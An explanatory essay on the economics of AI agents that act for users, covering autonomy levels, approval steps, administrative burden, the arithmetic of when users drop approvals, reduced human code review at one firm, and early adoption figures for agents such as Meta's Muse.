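# Commercial incentives for AI agents that act on a user's behalf

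## What does an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software, websites or accounts. A chatbot asked about a holiday replies with text, such as suggestions for flights and neighbourhoods to stay in. An agent given the same request can open the airline's website, fill in the passenger's name, pay for the ticket and put the flight times in the calendar. Most agents on sale today combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets the model's output move a mouse, press keys or send commands to other programs.

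Companies market these agents for errands such as booking travel, shopping, paying bills, making appointments and handling invoices. The company that makes an agent largely decides how much it may do before it has to ask the user, and that choice matters commercially. An agent that asks about everything saves its user very little work, but one that never asks can waste the user's money or send an email the user didn't want sent.

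The idea goes back at least to 1994, when an article by Pattie Maes of MIT, quoted in an Elon University collection of predictions, described "interface agents", programs that actively help a user with tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent with its own web browser on January 23, 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. ChatGPT agent followed on July 17, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented it as a merger of Operator with deep research, a tool that reads many websites and writes up what it finds. OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers and instruct through WhatsApp or Slack, took that name on January 30, 2026. *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) quotes its creator, Peter Steinberger, who at that time counted over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) for it on the code-sharing site GitHub. In September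 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent for phones and the web that is free for most uses. On September 29, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that run around the clock, each on its own cloud computer, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan on December 2, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

### Three days in Lisbon

In an invented example, a user who lives in Boston tells an agent, "Book me three days in Lisbon for under $1,500." The user is travelling alone and needs three hotel nights. The agent finds a non-refundable return fare for $620 and a refundable one for $790. A checked bag adds $70 and travel insurance adds $60. A hotel in the old centre charges $210 a night, and one a metro ride away charges $150.

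The full set (refundable fare, bag, insurance, central hotel) costs $1,550, which is $50 over the limit. Giving up any one of the four brings the trip within budget. The trip costs $1,480 without the bag, $1,490 without the insurance, $1,380 with the non-refundable fare, and $1,370 with the outlying hotel. All four options fit the request, but the agent's choice among them will matter a great deal to a user who falls ill the week before departure.

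| Choice | What hangs on it | Could the agent settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Work, family, the price of everything else | Yes, if it can read the user's calendar and the calendar is complete |
| Airline | A stopover, an awkward departure time, frequent-flyer points | Yes, if the user has saved a preference or has none |
| Refundable fare or not | $170 now, against losing $620 later | No. It depends on how firm the user's plans are |
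| Checked bag | $70 | Usually. Past trips give a good guess, and airlines tend to sell bags later as well |
| Insurance | $60 and a contract in the user's name | No. The user may already have cover through a bank card or an employer |
| Hotel area | $180 over three nights, and what the evenings are like | In part. It can cut the list to two or three, or book a room with free cancellation |

The right-hand column follows the rough rule that an agent can make a choice without asking if it already has the user's answer or if a wrong guess is easy to undo. Operator, for example, let users save standing instructions, such as which airlines to prefer on Booking.com, so the agent wouldn't need to ask about the airline. Other people would set a different threshold. Someone who flies every week may not want to be asked about a $170 difference.

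A longer request would help only up to a point. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics paper on markets with AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, separates two ways in which an agent can miss what its user wanted. The user may be unable to state their preferences fully or consistently, or the agent may misread what the user did state. The paper compares selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly trades off price against speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things (commute, schools, layout, resale value), and small errors in reporting them can affect the whole decision. Booking a trip is more like buying a house. The paper adds that an agent has to learn when to defer to its user, as well as how to act. The amount of money involved isn't a reliable guide to when the agent should defer. It probably has more reason to ask the user about the $60 insurance policy than about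 a choice between two similar $620 fares.

The wording of a request can change the result a lot, even when the user wants the same thing. In *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI reported trials in which the model behind Operator looked for a London concert hall for 150 people, with parking and wheelchair access, at under £90 an hour. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed it to the website's filters, and in 3 of 10 without those hints. Few users would think to mention the filters. However, ten attempts per prompt is a very small sample, and the model is now old.

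### The working loop

The model behind Operator worked in a cycle of looking, reasoning and acting. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes much the same cycle in OpenClaw, under the names observe, think and act. For the Lisbon request it would run like this:

1. The model reads the request and breaks it into steps: find dates, compare fares, compare hotels, add up the total, book.
2. The software sends the model a picture of the screen, say an airline's search page with an empty date field.
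3. The model reasons in text about what to do next, using this picture and the earlier ones, and names an action: click here, scroll down, type "Lisbon".
4. The software performs the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard and takes a new picture, and the cycle starts over.

The agent stops when the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. A single booking can take dozens of rounds, and the plan may change, for instance if the cheap fare has sold out.

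An agent can use a browser to act on any site that a person could use. It can also use an app connection to exchange data directly with a program, such as a calendar or an email account, without using the program's buttons. ChatGPT agent could do both. OpenAI gave the example of fetching calendar details through a connection while working visually on websites meant for people. In the Lisbon case, the agent might read the user's free dates through the calendar connection and then struggle through the airline's date picker in the browser.

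The agent's loop handles a click that buys a flight the same way as a click that sorts flights by price. Only the model's training, or separate software that watches for certain actions, can make the agent treat them differently. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user before steps with effects outside the browser session, such as submitting an order or sending an email. This relies on the model recognising such steps, and websites don't always label them clearly (a button marked "continue" may charge the card).

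The agent also needs a way to log in and a way to pay. Operator handed the browser to the user, who typed the password or card number while the agent took no screenshots. Later agents need less help from the user. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) reports that Dots can, with the user's permission, sign in to websites using passwords from 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. Meta and OpenAI now also offer payment credentials made for agents, which keep the real card number hidden from the model.

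Unlike the early Operator, the agents of 2026 also have a memory that lasts from one task to the next and a scheduler that starts work without a new request. These let an agent keep working after the booking. Infobae repeats an example from OpenAI in which the price of a television drops by $300 some weeks after the user bought it. The agent detects the drop, looks up the shop's price-matching policy and drafts a refund claim. An agent could watch the Lisbon fare in the same way. It could also, in principle, cancel the hotel and rebook a cheaper one, though the user might reasonably want to be told first.

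### Principal, latitude and approval

Economists use the word "principal" for the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. In the Lisbon example, the traveller is the principal. If the hotel runs its own agent to answer booking enquiries, the hotel is that agent's principal, and the two agents may haggle over the room.

Latitude is the range of actions an agent may take without asking its principal first. The Lisbon user might let the agent search, compare options, and reserve anything with free cancellation, but not pay. At an approval step, the agent stops until the principal agrees to a named action, such as paying $620 for a non-refundable fare. "Shall I go on?" isn't a useful approval step because the user can't tell what they are agreeing to.

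In hands-off use, the principal sets a goal and limits but doesn't approve individual actions. The Lisbon user would type the one sentence, with the $1,500 as the only limit, and hear nothing more about the trip until the confirmations arrive.

An agent's latitude is different from the number of tools it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly separates agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, from autonomy, how far the developer designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement. An agent that can only read fares, but checks them all night unattended, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. If an agent has the user's passwords and bank card and asks before every click, it has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

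### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington sort agents into five levels by the user's role. An agent can handle the Lisbon request at any of these levels.

| Level and user's role | How the work divides | The Lisbon request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user searches for flights and asks the agent to explain two sets of baggage rules, then books |
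| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any moment | The agent compares fares while the user picks the hotel, and the user takes the browser to pay |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for preferences | The agent asks whether the user would rather be able to cancel or stay in the centre, then reworks the trip |
| 4. Approver | The agent comes back only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent picks the non-refundable fare and the central hotel, and asks for a yes to $1,380 |
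| 5. Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch | The agent books, and the user finds out from the log |

Based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025, they put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3, and the agents Manus and Devin at Level 4. Their Level 5 examples were two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist. Muse and Dots, which came later, seem closest to Level 4 because they work in the background and check with the user before a purchase. But real products straddle the levels, and a Dots user can also step in at any time, which is more of a Level 2 feature.

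At Level 3 the agent asks the Lisbon user what they want, while at Level 4 it chooses for them and presents a finished proposal to accept or reject. A user who would happily have taken the metro every morning in exchange for a refundable ticket may therefore accept the $1,380 trip without ever learning that the swap was possible.

Scales of this sort are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating the risk of agents that companies build in-house, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues add the claim that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from how capable it is. Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 scale *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, suggested instead that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities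 progress.

The Lisbon table mostly supports Feng and colleagues, because one model with one set of tools could fill all five rows. Capability still sets a rough limit, since an agent that gets the dates wrong one time in five shouldn't be left to book alone. Within that limit, the developer chooses how much the agent does without the user, and the developer's source of revenue can influence that choice.

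Measuring an agent's level is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it misses a chosen success rate, the testers run it again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The result therefore depends on the agent's capability as well as its design. Suppose a developer ships an agent that users can interrupt only by switching it off, and it books the wrong week half the time. It is a Level 5 agent by design, but the test would rate it lower, or not at all. What the agent will do without asking matters to the person whose card it holds at least as much as whether it would pass the test.

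Hands-off use isn't confined to one level either. Every Level 5 agent is hands-off, but so is a Level 4 agent if its user has set the conditions for approval so loosely that it can book a $1,380 trip without asking. A user who taps yes to each request without reading it is also in effect letting the agent book anything, even though the approval steps remain. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent such rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval when the user hasn't listed them in advance.

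## Why would people and firms hand over administrative work?

Very little of the work in planning the Lisbon trip requires skill. The user has to find out which fares allow cancellation, type in a passport number, compare hotels across several sites, and perhaps sit on hold later because the airline has moved the return flight. Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the time, effort and strain of finding information, filling in forms, comparing options, chasing responses and complying with rules. Much of an agent's appeal is that it might reduce this burden.

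*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) developed the concept of administrative burden to describe how citizens experience the state. A later book of the same name (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) divides the burden into three costs. Learning costs come from searching for information about a service. Compliance costs come from meeting its rules, for instance by filling in forms and collecting documents. Psychological costs are the stress, the stigma and the feeling of losing control. A student applying for college aid in the United States has to discover that the aid exists and complete a long federal form, and may well feel stupid while doing it. In an interview with the journalist Kalena Thomhave, Moynihan distinguished burden from red tape, which tends to refer to the rules themselves. Burden is what a person experiences because of the rules, so the same form can be a heavier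 burden for someone who reads English poorly than for an accountant.

An agent should be best at compliance, since copying details from a user's documents into a form is close to what it does on an airline's booking page. It can also help users learn the rules, if it reads them correctly. It is less clear whether an agent relieves the strain, because a user who no longer has to wait on hold may worry instead about what the agent told the insurer.

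Herd and Moynihan write about government, but private companies create the same burdens. Martin, Delaney and Doyle put switching insurers and returning goods in the same category as applying for welfare. In *Admin* (2015), the legal scholar Elizabeth Emens uses "admin" to mean the office-type work of running a life or a household, such as making grocery lists, coordinating schedules, mailing packages and handling medical paperwork. She argues that women do more of it, often even in couples where both partners have jobs and want to share housework equally. If household agents work, they would mostly save time for whoever does the admin now.

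Some of this friction exists because somebody profits from it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, popularised the word "sludge" for friction that sellers or agencies create or leave in place. Subscriptions are the usual example. Groundwork Collaborative's *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026) cites a study of newspapers in which every paper let readers sign up online but fewer than half let them cancel online. It also cites a court finding that the radio company SiriusXM made customers talk to a live representative and sit through as many as five offers before they could cancel. Another study it cites found that harder cancellation can raise a company's revenue by 14% to over 200%, depending on the product. An agent that cancels subscriptions would therefore work against companies that earn money when customers give up.

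### Hours and dollars

Tax is the largest source of government paperwork in the United States. According to Herd and Moynihan, the Treasury creates 6.7 billion hours of work for taxpayers each year, nearly three-quarters of all the time citizens spend on federal forms.

The best-known figure for consumer hassles more broadly is Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that they cost American families at least $165 billion a year. Chad Maisel, a former White House adviser, and the Stanford economist Neale Mahoney multiplied the time people spend on each activity by average hourly earnings, using sources that include the American Time Use Survey, and added money lost to fees and scams. Most of the total isn't time, so it doesn't measure the size of the market for agents. ESPN Sioux Falls repeats a breakdown from USA Today that adds up to $166 billion, and the subtotals in a Groundwork Collaborative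 press release, *ICYMI*, are close to it. The right-hand column below is a rough guess at how far an agent could help.

| Item | Billions of dollars a year | Could an agent reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Junk fees (surprise charges added to a bill) | 90 | Partly. It can compare full prices, but it can't avoid a fee that every seller charges |
| Phone scams | 25.4 | Not much. This is a job for call filters |
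| Calls with health-insurance administrators | 21.6 | Perhaps most of it, if insurers will deal with agents |
| Waiting for medical services | 19.4 | Hardly, because the patient still has to be in the waiting room |
| Robocalls | 8 | Not much, for the same reason as phone scams |
| Waiting for government services | 1.6 | Where the agency offers the service online |

Without the fees and scams, about $50 billion remains. The part that best fits an agent is the $21.6 billion in calls to insurers, a figure based on a study published in 2020. The list leaves out a lot that people might gladly delegate, including tax returns, travel bookings and comparing electricity tariffs. The total also comes from advocates. WNYC's *Meet 'Project 2029' — and its war on the annoyance economy* reports that Maisel and Mahoney want a future president to take up the cause and expect it to win votes. That doesn't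 make their arithmetic wrong, and the 60% rise in time spent on the phone with customer service over two decades, which they also report, is hard to explain away.

Valuing the hours spent on paperwork at the average wage leaves out what people lose when they look at the paperwork and don't bother. Groundwork Collaborative cites a 2019 survey in which one in four people had delayed or gone without health care because of an administrative task, such as making an appointment. Herd and Moynihan report that nearly everyone eligible for Social Security claims it, while only about 65% of those eligible for food stamps do. They also describe an experiment in which helping families complete the federal student aid form raised college enrolment by 29%, so a form that takes an evening to fill in can evidently keep people out of college. The helpers weren't AI agents, and an agent may well do the job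 worse.

### Why a slightly worse decision can be good enough

In their paper on markets with AI agents, Shahidi and colleagues describe the demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent for what it helps them get, such as a gas grill or a lower price on one. They expect people to use agents in two situations. In the first, the agent makes a better decision than the user would, because the user lacks information or can't process it all. In the second, the agent's decision is about as good or even somewhat worse, but it takes the user far less effort.

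The second situation probably covers a lot of household admin. Suppose an agent finds the Lisbon user a fare that costs $15 more than the one the user would have found after an hour of searching. If the user values an hour at $30, the agent's fare is the better deal. The agent would still fail a test that scored it only on whether it found the cheapest ticket.

In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* (2026), Shahidi told LaMontagne that human intermediaries usually exist because they cost less than doing the job oneself, know something the customer doesn't, or have done that kind of deal many more times. He expects AI agents to fill the same roles. The paper therefore predicts that agents will catch on first in markets like real estate and job search, where many people already pay a human agent or use a large matching platform.

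The economist David Rothschild complicates this prediction in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, his reply to the paper. He accepts high-stakes markets as a starting point but thinks the larger returns may come later, from cheap, frequent transactions that aren't practical if a human has to take part in each one. He also complains that researchers tend to compare agents with an ideal decision-maker who knows nearly everything, when the real alternative is a person with limited time. People make mistakes too, such as getting the dates wrong when they book flights late at night. However, Rothschild distinguishes an agent that assists from one that completes the transaction. If an agent only presents a shortlist, its user can compare the list with what they would have found alone. Once it can commit the user's money, a misunderstanding costs much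 more.

Shahidi and colleagues also consider that people attempt tasks they would have skipped when those tasks take less effort. This effect may matter more than saving time on existing chores. An agent could work out what is wrong with a sink, order the part, pick a plumber and arrange the visit. It can keep trying after repeated failures and continue a negotiation for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than patience. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents starting to negotiate summer 2027 rentals in January 2026.

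Whether a small refund is worth claiming can depend on how much an agent may do without the customer's approval. Suppose a shop owes a customer $12, and getting it back takes 40 minutes of online chat. At $30 an hour, that is $20 of the customer's time, so the claim isn't worth making. If an agent does the work and the customer spends only 15 minutes approving steps, that time is worth $7.50 and the claim is worthwhile. A $5 refund wouldn't justify even 15 minutes, so it is worth claiming only if the customer can hand it over in a minute or two and forget about it. Demand for hands-off use should therefore be strongest for tasks so small that nobody does them today. This part of the argument is mostly theory, though the student aid experiment suggests that a good deal of worthwhile paperwork goes undone.

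### At what error rate do approvals stop paying?

The same arithmetic can show when a user would rather not be asked for approval. In a hypothetical example, booking a trip by hand takes 60 minutes, and the user values an hour at $30. An agent that asks for approval takes 15 minutes of the user's attention and still makes a $400 mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong week, in 0.5% of bookings. A hands-off agent takes two minutes to instruct, and nobody checks its choices.

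| Way of booking | User's time | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 minutes, $30 | Assumed to be zero | $30 |
| Agent with approvals | 15 minutes, $7.50 | 0.5% of $400, or $2 | $9.50 |
| Agent, hands-off | 2 minutes, $1 | $400 × error rate | $1 + $400 × error rate |

Hands-off use is cheaper than approvals as long as $1 plus $400 times the error rate is less than $9.50, which means an error rate below 2.125%. At a 1% error rate, a hands-off booking costs $5 on average. At 3%, it costs $13, and the user would do better to keep the approval steps.

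The agent does the searching and typing with or without approval steps. Hands-off use removes the supervision cost, meaning the time and attention the user spends checking the agent's work. In this example, the user is certain to save 13 minutes, worth $6.50, but accepts a higher chance of losing $400. A user who cares only about the average cost would want the approval steps back only if the error rate rose to more than four times its level under approvals.

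Written as a formula, the break-even error rate is

break-even rate = error rate with approvals + (hourly value of time × hours of supervision saved) ÷ cost of a mistake

The result moves a good deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.1% |
| User values an hour at $60 | 3.75% |
| User values an hour at $15 | 1.3% |
| A mistake costs $1,600 | 0.9% |

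A busy consultant and a shop assistant could therefore both be right to reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. The shop assistant's real threshold is probably lower still, since $400 is a bigger loss on a small income. Herd and Moynihan find that poorer people tend to face more paperwork and have fewer resources to deal with it. So the people with the most paperwork to delegate may also be the least able to afford a mistake by an unsupervised agent.

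Most of the saving comes from using an agent at all. Going from booking a trip by hand to using an agent with approvals saves $20.50. Removing the approvals saves at most another $8.50, and only if the agent never makes a mistake, which is hardly worth the risk for someone who books one trip a year. The incentive to remove approvals grows with the number of tasks, because a user with one spare hour a week can supervise four such tasks at 15 minutes each, or start thirty unsupervised at two minutes each.

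The example assumes that the user knows the agent's error rate, which is unlikely. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 54% chance of completing twenty bookings without a mistake, so even a careful user would often think it was reliable. The example also assumes that every mistake costs $400. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5,000 loss would add $5 per booking to the cost in the hands-off row and lower the break-even rate to about 0.9%. Finally, the 0.5% figure assumes that the user reads what they approve. A user who approves every request without reading it would save time by turning approvals off, but could instead start reading the requests.

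### In firms, somebody has to check the work

A firm can make the same calculation using wages instead of free time. It has more reason than a household to care about the result, because it may repeat a task thousands of times a month and can see the hours on its payroll. It can also estimate an agent's error rate by checking a sample, which a household with twenty bookings would struggle to do. An agent can also work faster than staff by requesting and comparing many quotes at once. Shahidi and colleagues list procurement between businesses among the markets where agents may be adopted early, because comparing suppliers takes so much effort that firms already pay specialised consultants to help.

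But the wage bill only falls if checking the agent's work takes less time than doing it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from software companies, which adopted agents early and keep a dated record of every change. Programmers submit proposed changes in packages called pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges them into the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Because developers adopted the tools in different months, the study could compare the change in each developer's monthly output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed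 the same in those months. This should keep a company-wide push or a busy season from being counted as an effect of AI, but it can't rule out that some people adopted AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The study attributes only part of this increase to AI. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools and kept rising with use, and the main estimate puts the total effect at 1.46 times the earlier output. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't adopted yet, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

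He and colleagues found a clearer change in reviewing. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at around half, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up mostly by bypassing its human reviewers. It measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect these changes.

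It's hard to tell whether the thinner reviewing did any damage. Reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change, didn't become more common. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers suggest treating its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

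Human review hasn't declined equally everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests without signs of AI use that got a human review stayed near 80% throughout. The share was lower for pull requests with such signs, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific contributors accounted for it. Firms can adopt agents and keep human review, though they may need to pay for more reviewers.

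Accounts departments face a similar choice, but a programmer can usually undo a bad change, while a clerk may not be able to recover a wrong payment. Suppose a firm receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent matches each one to an order and a delivery note, and a clerk spends three minutes checking the result before the firm pays. The checking takes 100 hours a month and costs $3,000 at $30 an hour. The firm then lets the agent pay any invoice under $1,000 that matches its order exactly, and 1,600 qualify. The clerk checks the other 400 in 20 hours, which saves the firm $2,400 a month, or $1.50 per unchecked invoice. If a wrong payment costs the firm $300 on average, the change saves money overall if it leads to fewer than eight extra wrong payments a month, or one in every 200 unchecked invoices.

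Similarly, He and colleagues advise software companies to decide in advance which work may skip human review. The invoice limit works only while the errors are honest mistakes. A dishonest supplier who discovers the limit can start sending bills for $990, so the firm would still need to check a random sample of the small invoices.

### Pleasure in choosing, and paperwork that grows back

This calculation treats the user's hour as a cost, but many travellers enjoy reading about neighbourhoods and looking at hotel rooms, and for them an hour of planning is part of the holiday. In the example, their 60 minutes would cost much less than $30, and the agent would lose its main advantage. A review of Emens's article in Jotwell, an online law journal, distinguishes admin from hobbies because people don't usually do admin for its own sake. Planning a trip can involve both. A traveller may want to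 pick the hotel personally but have no wish to compare baggage rules, and an agent with the right latitude could handle only the baggage rules.

People also learn what they want by choosing. Someone who looks through twenty hotels may discover that they care about a quiet street. An agent could also help people discover such preferences by asking good questions, and Rothschild thinks agents may turn out to be good at this, but hands-off use doesn't allow for questions.

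A more serious objection is that automation can create more paperwork. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter at almost no cost, each applicant has good reason to apply for many more jobs. Employers then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. The market as a whole may work worse than before, even though every applicant has acted sensibly. The rise in pull requests at He and colleagues' company is partly similar, because writing code became much easier there while reviewing it still took as much work.

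Companies and government agencies can also change their behavior in response to agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect some sellers to make their prices more confusing to defeat agents that compare them. They recall that many economists expected easy searching on the internet to remove price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen. Companies also use AI to deal with customers. Maisel and Mahoney's report describes an attempt to get an airline refund in which the airline's AI phone agent failed three times to understand the request and then hung up. The refund took about an hour of the customer's time, spread over several days. If customers send agents to do the waiting, an airline might hire more staff, or it might let queues grow because it thinks longer waits no longer annoy anyone. Similarly, a government agency whose applicants all use agents has less reason to shorten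 its forms, which would leave people without an agent worse off than they are now.

Companies that sell help with paperwork can also have an interest in keeping the paperwork. Herd and Moynihan give the example of return-free filing, in which the tax authority fills in the return from data it already holds and the taxpayer only has to confirm it. About 40% of American taxpayers have finances simple enough for this, and a Brookings Institution report estimated that the system could save $2 billion and 225 million hours. California began a small pilot in 2005, which its users liked. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, spent $13 million on federal lobbying as the Obama administration pushed to expand the idea, and another $1 million opposing a candidate for California state comptroller who supported the pilot. Return-free filing would save taxpayers with simple finances more time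 than any agent could, because they would have no form to fill in. A developer that earns money when its agent fills in forms would have some of the same reasons as Intuit to oppose it.

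## How much do people and firms delegate in practice?

The economic case for hands-off use is about people who would let an agent handle a whole purchase. Most published figures group them with people who approve each purchase and people who use an agent only to find a product, then order it themselves.

### Muse's first six weeks

Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. On the company's third-quarter earnings call on October 21, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people had set up accounts. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that about a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used Muse "on any given day". The number who used it over a whole week could be anything from 2.5 million, if the same people came back every day, to nearly everybody with an account.

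The total is consistent with the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate of 10.9 million downloads, cited in The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*. The article adds that ChatGPT took 123 days to pass 10 million. But Muse is free for most uses and Meta's apps reach 3.64 billion people a day, so rapid sign-ups are less surprising than they would be for a start-up.

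How many people keep using an agent is a better measure of demand than how many try it. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cites Sensor Tower data on 14-day retention, the share of new users who return two weeks later. Muse's was 23%, compared with an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT, Grok and Claude.

Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use. Accounts of the call differ on how much people spend. Marketing Brew and wallstreet-online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* report that over a quarter of users had shopped with Muse and that the average purchase was above $200. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* also gives an average of $200 per purchase. But Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users averaged over $200 per purchase, and in Cadena 3's *Muse de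 Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* the quarter refers only to active users who shop.

In Marketing Brew's version, 2.5 million people (a quarter of 10 million) had shopped with Muse at all. In Asianet Newsable's, 2.5 million spent over $200 at a time, so the total number of shoppers must be larger. In Cadena 3's, nearly three in four shoppers average $200 or less. The average-purchase reading seems more likely because more outlets took the remark that way, but they are all paraphrasing one speaker, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even a true average of $200 could come from a few laptops and plane tickets among many $30 orders.

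None of these versions shows how much people delegated. Someone who "shops" with an agent may be asking it to compare coffee machines. Muse checks with its user before it buys, so a person presumably approved most of the purchases.

There is better evidence that many people gave Muse access to their accounts within six weeks. Muse uses a connector from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. Cadena 3 reports that, according to Zuckerberg, Plaid told Meta it hadn't seen similar activity in its connector from any other service. Users also connected their email and calendars, which Zuckerberg took as a sign that they trusted Muse's security, but they may equally have clicked through the permission screens without much thought.

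Economists expected people to delegate small, tedious jobs that they put off, and the tasks Meta tends to mention are similar. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described users who had saved money on insurance, tracked down unclaimed refunds, and got a cable bill cut by $85 a month. Meta is selling the agent and chose these examples, which don't show how often such errands succeed.

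### Four rides in Halloween week

Meta's user figures don't show how many orders agents place, but a shop or a taxi app can count them. Uber gave such a count in early November, on its third-quarter earnings call. In the week of Halloween, it handled 320 million trips and deliveries. According to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, agents placed 500 of the Uber Eats orders and booked four of the rides, or fewer than two in every million trips and deliveries.

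Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026) attributes the numbers to Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy. The delivery company DoorDash has had a similar experience, with only a few hundred agent orders so far, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026).

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite meal takes 90. This leaves little time for an agent to save. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to tell the agent what to do, and the user values an hour at $30. The agent then saves 30 seconds on a ride, which is worth 25 cents. If a car sent to the wrong address costs the user $15, the agent has to get the ride right at least 59 times in 60 to break even with the app.

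Choosing a $200 coffee machine, by contrast, might take 45 minutes by hand and five with an agent, which saves $20 worth of the user's time. If a bad choice costs $50 in postage and trouble, the user would break even if the agent chose badly 40% of the time. These inputs are invented, but the gap between the two results is wide enough that it would remain even if the inputs changed considerably. This gap may partly explain why Muse's users shop with it while hardly anyone uses an agent to call a car.

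So Uber's count is strong evidence about Uber but weaker evidence about agents in general. According to Expansión, booking by agent isn't available in every market, and nobody had publicly confirmed that people in Mexico could complete a ride through the main assistants. Uber may also have missed some agents, since one that works through the user's own browser and login can look much like the user. But even if the true count were a thousand times the 504 orders Uber found, agents would still account for only about 0.16% of the week's business.

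### Looking with AI, booking by hand

Hotels ought to suit agents better than taxis do, because comparing hotels takes so long. PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* reported by early August 2026 that traffic from large language models accounted for less than 1% of room nights at Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, Priceline and Agoda. The City Weekly's *This battered travel stock is seen as an AI victim* reports that the figure covers both paid and unpaid traffic, and that management says the share has barely changed.

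This measure is much looser than Uber's because it doesn't require an agent to do anything. It counts a traveller who asks a chatbot about hotels in Porto, follows a link to Booking.com and books a room there themselves. "Less than 1%" can still be a fairly large number. Booking Holdings sold 345 million room nights in the third quarter of 2026, according to TourMaG's *Booking Holdings*, and 1% of that would be about 3.5 million nights. The share that agents booked themselves must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

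People seem to be using AI to search before they book. Booking Holdings wrote down the value of Kayak, its travel price comparison site, by $457 million. The City Weekly reports that the company blamed the rising cost of attracting customers as AI answers absorb search traffic. AI can therefore take business from a comparison site while having little effect on the companies that take the bookings.

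Walmart's experience is consistent with this. For a time, shoppers could buy its products inside ChatGPT through a feature called Instant Checkout. PhocusWire reports that Walmart found the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, was three times lower there than on its own website. The comparison is imperfect because someone chatting about products may be at an earlier stage of shopping than someone who has gone to Walmart's site.

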